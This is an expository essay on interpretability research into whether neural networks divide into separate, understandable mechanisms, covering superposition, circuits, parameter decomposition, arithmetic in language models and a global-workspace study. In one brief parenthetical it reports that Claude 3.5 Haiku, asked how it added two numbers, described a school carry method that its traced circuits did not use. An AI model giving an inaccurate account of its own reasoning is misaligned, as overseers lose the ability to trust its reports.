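In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, placed them at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

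Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° ≈ 0.31. If feature 1 is present with strength 1, a component that looks for feature 2 therefore picks up a false signal of 0.31. Directions two corners apart give cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The signals for all five features are:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
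| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Neurons that subtract 0.31 and replace negative totals with zero would remove every false signal in the first two rows. In the third row, however, they would remove the true signals for features 1 and 3 and leave only the false signal for feature 2.

This arrangement is tolerable only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is absent only half the time, that happens on 81% of inputs.

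The pentagon also explains why a neuron can respond to unrelated things. Suppose the two dimensions are the outputs of two neurons, and feature 1 lies along the first. That neuron responds at strength 1 to feature 1 and at 0.31 to features 2 and 5. The second responds at 0.95 to feature 2 and at 0.59 to feature 3. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Rotating the pentagon can't give each feature its own neuron, because there are five features and only two neurons.

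Large networks have room for many more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks are in effect noisy simulations of much larger ones, in which every feature would have its own neuron. If so, mechanisms might be separate in the larger network and mixed only in the neurons of the real one. But the researchers say it is very unclear how far their toy-model results apply to real networks. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay changed the amount of superposition.

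### Cutting a network into clusters

One way to measure modularity is to treat a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and look for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual score, the normalised cut:

n-cut = ½ Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links from group Xᵢ to all other groups, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over the neurons in Xᵢ, of the strength of each neuron's links. Suppose a network splits into two groups, each with a volume of 20, and the links between them add up to 2. The score is ½(2/20 + 2/20) = 0.1. If those links add up to 10 instead, the score is 0.5. A lower score means a more modular network.

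A low score could reflect a few large weights among many small ones. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) therefore compared each trained network with 50 random ones, made by shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros but destroys their arrangement. If the trained network scores lower than its shuffled copies, the arrangement itself must be modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, states its finding in its title.

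But even a very low score shows only where the strong connections are. A cluster could do ten unrelated jobs, and two mechanisms in superposition could share every neuron and never appear as separate clusters. To find out whether a group of neurons does one job, researchers have to observe when the network uses the group and what changes when they remove it.

### Groups of neurons in a language model

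In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to influence predictions on the same prompts. For each of about ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons most influenced the model's next-token prediction and kept the top five in each layer. They then linked neurons that were selected together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting graph into "communities" of at most 128 neurons.

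They tested the communities on another ten million prompts, measuring changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ. A community passed on a prompt if removing it changed the predictions substantially (at least 0.7), and keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers hardly changed them (at most 0.2). They always kept a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts. They also checked that the layers mattered for the prompt.

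One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On typical prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six, plus four neurons that are always important, out of the 86,016 in those layers gave a divergence of just 0.053. Another community of 42 neurons helps the model multiply, both in arithmetic problems and when converting kilometres to miles.

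These are good examples of separable parts, and the method found thousands of communities without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance. But the communities cover a small part of what the model does. On 10.3% of the new prompts, some community passed the tests in at least one layer, and on 3.3%, in at least twelve layers. Even on these prompts, the community explains only what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute. Shilov and colleagues say the remaining prompts may involve computations that don't depend on a few neurons, or the search may have missed some communities.

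Other studies find usable groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues used a circuit of roughly 100 MLP neurons to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that models reuse particular combinations of neurons across related features. This reuse could shorten a description, but it also means that changing one combination may affect several features.

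### Backups and spread-out skills

The usual test of a part is to remove it and see what the model can no longer do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The models had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training and leads some networks to learn backups. The experiments also gave evidence that mechanisms can be separated, because disabling a layer typically affected only a small number of later layers.

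In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in individual attention heads, using a million tokens of text. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right token, but replacing its output with one from another text lowers the score by only 0.5. The rest of the model must have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed this effect, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete. It occurred even for some heads in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate.

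Self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a removed one, makes removal a poor measure of a part's importance. A mechanism and its backup could still each be easy to understand, so self-repair doesn't show that mechanisms can't be separated. But a catalogue of mechanisms would need to describe both and explain when the backup takes over.

A group of neurons can also contain several sets that produce the same effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model is asked only for the main character. In three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, this made the model prefer "Simba", or the equivalent wrong answer, on 28 of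 32 questions, while random sets of 12 neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the model's answer, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Within each group, the neurons' effects roughly added up, and fewer than 2% of pairs interacted by more than a set threshold. This is encouraging for studying parts separately, but it covers only pairs within small, hand-picked groups.

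Another experiment by Yavuz shows why neurons can't be identified as a distinct part just because removing them has an effect. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every capital. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they contained information about the particular city.

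Michaud, who had proposed that networks learn indivisible quanta, later took part in a study that complicates the idea. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studies how to move one skill from a large general model into a small specialised one. It found that skills are often not perfectly localised in any set of removable components, so engineers often can't isolate a skill cleanly just by deleting the other components. The study therefore tried further training with a penalty that moves the wanted skill into removable components while the model unlearns the other skills.

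### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

A skill that is spread over many neurons could still correspond to a distinct part of the weights. For example, a layer might turn "cat" into "purrs" and "dog" into "barks". Its weight matrix can be the sum of two simpler matrices, one for each job, and both may involve every neuron. If the "cat" and "dog" directions are perpendicular, deleting the "dog" matrix doesn't change the output when the input is about cats.

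Any matrix can be written as a sum of other matrices in infinitely many ways. The method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025 looks for the sum in which the network needs as few parts as possible to process each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the first version kept only the parts with the most influence on each example. Its successor broke the weights into smaller pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input.

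The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Part c detects one direction in the activations, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. Δ is whatever the parts leave out. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

For every token, the second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the model with each part at some strength between g and 1. A part with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength, and the output should remain the same. Training minimises

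β₁E_worst + β₂E_random + β₃ Σ gᵖ + β₄F + β₅‖Δ‖²

The two E terms are the errors in the model's predictions, the first when an adversary picks the most damaging strengths it can find and the second when the strengths are random. The third term keeps the number of important parts low. F penalises parts that matter on many inputs, which encourages the method to split a part that does two jobs. The last term keeps Δ small, and each β sets the weight of its term.

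The adversary helps rule out decompositions that give the right outputs but reveal nothing about the network. For example, one could invent a separate part for each training example, built only to give the right output on that example. This would work if the researchers always switched off all the other parts. When some of the supposedly unneeded parts stay on, the invented parts interfere with each other and the output goes wrong.

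In toy models whose mechanisms were already known, this family of methods recovered those mechanisms even when they spanned several neurons, heads or layers, or worked on features in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied their version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 parts, but the method used only about 10,000 in total and an average of 205 per token. When they allowed up to four times as many parts, the number used stayed about the same. Two activation-based methods, by contrast, kept dividing their features more finely as their dictionaries grew. One would expect a stable count if the network had a definite number of parts.

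The parts don't shorten the description of the whole network. The researchers split matrices containing about 28 million of the model's weights. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers. The description is shorter for individual inputs, since 205 parts contain only 1% to 3% as many numbers as the matrices do. This is what one would hope for from a network with many separate mechanisms and no short summary.

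The separation is still far from clean. When the researchers kept only the parts with nonzero importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. By changing supposedly unimportant parts, the adversary produced a divergence of 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching for damaging strengths. After 320 rounds the divergence reached 40, enough to wreck the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise that would never matter in practice, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

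The size of a circuit depends heavily on this choice. For a prompt in which the model must close an angle bracket, a circuit of 14 parts gave the right answer with everything else switched off, but failed completely against the adversary. On a slightly shorter version of the prompt, a circuit that withstood the adversary had 162 parts.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components. The method recovers parts of a well-known circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence received something. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed an attention pattern in that circuit. But the method doesn't isolate every mechanism, and some may need to be divided more finely.

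### Many explanations for one small network

Even if a network divides into parts, it may divide in more than one way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then for ways to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR. The researchers then started with two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether. All 159 passed the standard test, which is to change a variable inside the network and check that the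 output changes as the algorithm predicts.

A blog post, *Paper Spotlight*, shows how this can happen with a simpler network. Its three hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₁ AND x₂, and the output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is above ½. Two students interpret this calculation differently, both using correct algebra. One groups the sum as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃), where the brackets mean "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and so reads the output neuron as an OR gate. The other uses 1 − h₃, which means "not both", and h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which means "at least one", and so reads the output neuron as an AND gate.

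When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as they trained the network on more tasks, up to four tasks at once. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so they might have fewer alternative interpretations, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check. The last layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

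Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. The two students would make the same predictions about any change to the weights, so their disagreement has no practical effect. But two circuits that use different neurons lead to different predictions about which damage will matter, and an engineer would need to know which is right.

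Stricter tests can rule out some of the alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces this behaviour, and so does B alone, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If we set B to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but an account that includes only A predicts 0. Only the account with both components predicts the output correctly in every such test.

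Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits' connections differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. Yet connections found with one kind of token generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and they were able to distinguish the two with the same tests.

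This reply may not apply everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the argument of Méloux and colleagues and reports that its own alternative circuits are not interchangeable. Researchers who find several circuits for one behaviour therefore have to test whether the circuits do the same thing.

### Evidence that would show a clean division

A convincing demonstration that mechanisms can be separated would divide a large model into parts without tailoring them to behaviours chosen in advance. Using only the parts needed for each input, the model should predict ordinary text nearly as well as it does with all of them. Adding back any plausible combination of the other parts should make little difference, even if that combination was not used in training the method. Running the method again from a different random start should give the same parts, or parts that researchers can show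 to be equivalent.

Researchers would also have to measure how the parts interact. They could remove each part alone, use the results to predict the effect of removing two together, and check the prediction on a large random sample of pairs. As a control, they could apply the same method to small networks known to be orderly or tangled, such as the two that draw the same skull. The method should separate the parts of the orderly networks much more cleanly than those of the tangled ones.

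The number of parts needed for each token might instead keep rising with the accuracy researchers demand, even as the methods improve, until it approaches the total number in the network. That would give researchers good reason to think that the network doesn't divide into separate mechanisms, and that the small circuits they had found were approximations that work only on easy cases.

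## Whether language models use general algorithms or many special rules

Even if a language model divides cleanly into parts, its description will be short only if a few of them account for most of its behavior. A model could have one mechanism that adds any two numbers, or thousands that each help with certain sums. Addition is a good test because small networks that add modulo a prime show what a general algorithm looks like inside a transformer. Researchers have looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text and have given three different accounts of what they found.

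### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Only a few attention heads mattered. They copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. On problems the model could solve, this circuit accounted for 96% of its performance.

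In each of those MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough. Most respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. An automated comparison matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

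Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results that end in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a second range, from 140 to 160, would leave only 158. The real neurons raise the scores of candidates rather than strictly ruling any out, but their effects combine in the same way.

When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes don't seem to come from having too few rules. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

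Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories of rule in advance. A neuron that fits the category "result between 150 and 180" could also be part of something more systematic that nobody thought to include.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more systematic structure in GPT-J and Pythia, two of the same models, and in a close relative of the Llama model. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Early in each model, the activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

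a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the numbers along a line, and each pair of waves places them around a circle. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum such as 36 + 59, then ran it again with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the first number's activations with those the helix formula predicts for 36, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 95 rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the actual activations for 36. Using nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method instead of the helix raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

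GPT-J has 28 layers. When it adds two numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent those numbers to the last token position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the "clock" algorithm, which adds numbers by adding their angles.

However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, though they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. They also warn that the clock could be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect.

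### One sum in three accounts

The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They used circuit tracing, which replaces the model's MLP neurons with more interpretable features and maps how the features active on one prompt influence each other.

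They found two pathways that run in parallel. One works with rough sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92. The other works with last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The numbers that end in 5 and lie closest to 92 are 85 and 95. Since 95 is only 3 away, the model answers 95. It never needs to carry a 1, because the rough pathway settles the tens digit. (When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, with a carry.)

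The helix gives similar information about the same sum:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. A model can therefore get the last digit from the short periods and use the long one only for the approximate size, as Claude does.

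The bag of heuristics and the helix can also be two descriptions of the same neuron. A neuron that computes cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and is active only when the result is above 0.9 would detect sums that end in 5, because the cosine is 1 for those sums and at most 0.81 for all others. Nikankin and colleagues could correctly list this neuron as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could correctly describe it as reading one of the helix's circles. In GPT-J, waves fitted to the inputs of the most important neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

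The accounts still differ on whether the rules are independent. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence for a single algorithm is that a helix for a + b, described by nine quantities, can replace the activations at the last position. At some layers it works better than a 27-dimensional statistical summary. But a model that represents every number as a helix would presumably represent its answer as one too, even if it had looked the answer up in a table. The helix is therefore good evidence that the model uses a shared format for numbers, but it leaves open whether the model has a general method for getting from two numbers to their sum.

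In Claude, part of that step is a small table. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, in which case the entry for 6 and 9 covers 200 of the 10,000 sums. "General algorithm" and "special rules" are therefore two ends of a scale, and Claude's method falls between them. So does the school method, which relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums and is still called an algorithm.

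The table entries are also general in that Claude uses them outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a column of rising costs. A catalogue could describe the feature once and list where Claude uses it, although the researchers don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

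### Board games and orbits

Researchers have studied addition, which has a known formula. They have also asked whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence learns a model of the system that produces the sequence, often called a world model.

The best-known example comes from the board game Othello, in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and co-authors trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. Its top prediction was almost always a legal move. They then trained small classifiers to read the state of each square from the transformer's activations. The classifiers were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted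 moves changed to fit that position.

A 2024 LessWrong post titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" argued that the network works out the board with many local rules, rather than with the compact world model it had seemed to have. Nikankin and colleagues cite this result and note that such rules are enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but that no heuristic for arithmetic is likely to cover every result.

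Counting the possible captures in Othello supports them. Every capture involves a new disc, another disc of the same colour in a straight line from it, and only opposing discs between the two. The new disc can't go on the four central squares, which are full from the start, so there are 960 such arrangements. A network with a separate rule for each arrangement would play legally in every position. One sentence and a diagram could describe all 960 rules, but the description would be accurate only if the network had learned every rule equally well. The two findings about Othello are therefore compatible, because the first concerns what the activations represent and the second concerns how the network computes it.

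Vafa and co-authors (2025) used orbits to test for a deeper kind of world model. They trained a transformer on simulated paths of planets, and it predicted future positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted those predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program didn't find this law, and it found different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

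The network had evidently not organised its predictions around force, but it didn't necessarily rely on many special rules instead. A planet that orbits one star follows an ellipse, and Kepler described these ellipses with a few compact laws decades before Newton explained them. A network could contain something like Kepler's laws and still do badly on questions about force. Further training on a few examples also measures what a network learns easily, and may miss some of what it already contains. The experiment is still a good reason not to infer from accurate predictions that a network has learned a particular general law.

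### How much the accounts cover

Researchers chose to study addition, Othello and orbits because they expected to find structure. To judge how typical these cases are, we need to know how much of a model's ordinary behaviour anyone can explain.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say even the successful cases they published capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" behind even simple responses.

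Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe where the losses occur. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using features, only about a hundred of which are active at each token. When they replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with this network, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure for all text could be different.

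To study a single prompt, the method adds "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output matches the original model's exactly only because of these nodes, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why.

The resulting graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning the less important parts cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The two pathways for 36 + 59 are a summary that people made by grouping related features.

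The results for sparse autoencoders are similar. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when GPT-4 ran with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million entries, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4. That is at the mild end of Bushnaq's rough estimate. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues had a shortfall of similar size. These results come from different models and methods, so comparing them doesn't measure progress, but each method failed to capture much of what the model learned late in training.

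Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after disappointing results when it tested them on detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did this almost perfectly. The autoencoder features transferred less well than one would expect if they were the model's own general concepts. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant concept or split it into many narrow features. Researchers at Anthropic continue to use autoencoders.

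Low coverage is weak evidence that a model consists of special rules, because the method can fail for other reasons. For example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in several languages. One important interaction works by changing which tokens an attention head attends to, so their method couldn't detect it. A general mechanism that relied mainly on attention might appear in the graph as many unrelated fragments.

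A model can use general and special mechanisms at the same time to answer the same question. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude activates features for Texas, which then lead to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento", so this procedure is general, with the state as a variable. But Claude also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, like a memorised answer. The researchers found several parallel routes on almost every prompt.

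### A shared workspace

If many circuits can use intermediate results such as "Texas", a general principle might describe how circuits exchange information, even if the circuits themselves are all different. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) proposes such a principle. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read.

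Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is how much h_final would change if h_ℓ changed slightly. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects that depend on one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then scoring words as the model normally does after its last layer gives a list of words that the activations tend to promote. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

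The researchers then swapped these directions, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they exchanged "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether different circuits read the same direction, they replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Swaps worked less often in a larger set with sixteen kinds of question, producing the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

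In a further test, they split the model's activations for a concept into a combination of 16 word directions, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. The model's task was to think of an item in a category and then name it. Swapping the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. A small part of the representation therefore controls most of what the model can report.

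Other abilities don't seem to depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, they removed the ten most active word directions at each token. The strongest version of this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

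A shared format could make a description much shorter. If a thousand circuits produce information, another thousand use it, and every pair has its own code, the description must cover a million codes. If all the circuits share one format, it need only cover that format and the two thousand connections between the circuits and the format. This would also ease the worry that interactions between mechanisms make a catalogue of them useless.

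But the workspace doesn't explain how the circuits work. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, but not whether the model added 4 and 17 with a clock, a table or a bag of heuristics. Small numbers were also among the concepts that swapped least reliably. The model may handle them outside the workspace, or in directions that don't match the words for them.

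The workspace also holds only about 25 active word directions at a time, which account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Removing it changes most ordinary next-word predictions relatively little. Language models may therefore use general machinery for flexible reasoning and many specialised circuits for routine text, but the experiments don't show that the circuits for routine text are specialised.

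Anthropic published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory behind the comparison. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the study, but it was not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and adds that the finding doesn't settle whether Claude has experiences.

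The analogy with the brain has limits, which Gurnee's team acknowledge. In the brain theory, separate processors compete to enter the workspace and receive its contents back through loops. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and because it selects directions for their effect on words, some connection with verbal reports is built in. The results on hidden reasoning steps and on the tasks the model can still do when the workspace is removed are more informative, because the method didn't guarantee them.

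### Exceptions to a rule, or no rule

All of these accounts leave out some cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the rare ones to matter most for safety. The model might handle a rare case as an exception, by overriding a general mechanism. Or it might have no general mechanism, and what looks like one might just be its special rules for common cases.

We can't tell from a model's answers whether it uses a general algorithm or many special rules. Llama 3.1 got 98% of the 10,000 sums right. Listing its 200 or so mistakes takes about 21 bits each, or 4,200 bits, while the full table of answers takes about 76,000. GPT-J got only 80.5% right, and listing its mistakes would take about 41,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers" therefore describes Llama's answers much better than GPT-J's, but both models could be using the same kind of mechanism. Both do worse on larger numbers. Noise in one mechanism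 used for all the sums could produce that pattern, and so could a collection of rules learned from text in which large numbers are less common.

English verbs would make a better experiment, because they have a known rule and known exceptions. Researchers could look for the components that a model needs for "went" but not for regular past tenses such as "walked", and disable them. If the model treats "went" as an exception to a rule, it should then apply the rule and write "goed", as young children do. If it has no rule, its predictions should become less certain or it should choose another familiar verb. The researchers would also have to test invented verbs, since a model that had only memorised common verbs should fail on those.

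The same approach could work for skills with no known rule. Researchers would identify a mechanism using only common cases, then use it to predict the model's answers on rare ones, including its mistakes, and the effects of edits. They would then add more groups of cases and count the total number of components needed to explain them. If the total levels off, the model mostly handles rare cases with general machinery. If it rises in proportion to the number of cases, the model relies on special rules. Researchers could check the method on two small networks, one that calculates sums and one that has memorised them.

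Current evidence on addition favours an intermediate answer, in which models apply a modest number of special rules to a shared representation of numbers. For most of what language models write, researchers have explained too small a share, and selected it too carefully, to show whether the models use general algorithms or many special rules.

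## How regularisation and initialisation affect simplicity

The same small network may memorise a table of sums or learn to calculate them, depending on its training settings. Experiments that vary these settings test whether training determines how orderly a network becomes. But "simple" has several meanings, and a setting that favours one kind of simplicity may have no effect on another.

Suppose two grids of weights each have 100 rows and 100 columns. In the first, every weight is 1. In the second, the weights on the diagonal are 1 and the rest are 0. The rank of a grid is the smallest number of row-and-column patterns that add up to it. The first grid has rank 1, because all its rows are the same, and the second has rank 100. But the second has only 100 nonzero weights, while the first has 10,000. The second also has a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights),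 at 10 instead of 100. Both grids have very short descriptions.

### Strong patterns first

Theorists can work out exactly how one kind of simplicity arises in a two-layer linear network. Each neuron in such a network outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, even when that sum is negative. The network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently.

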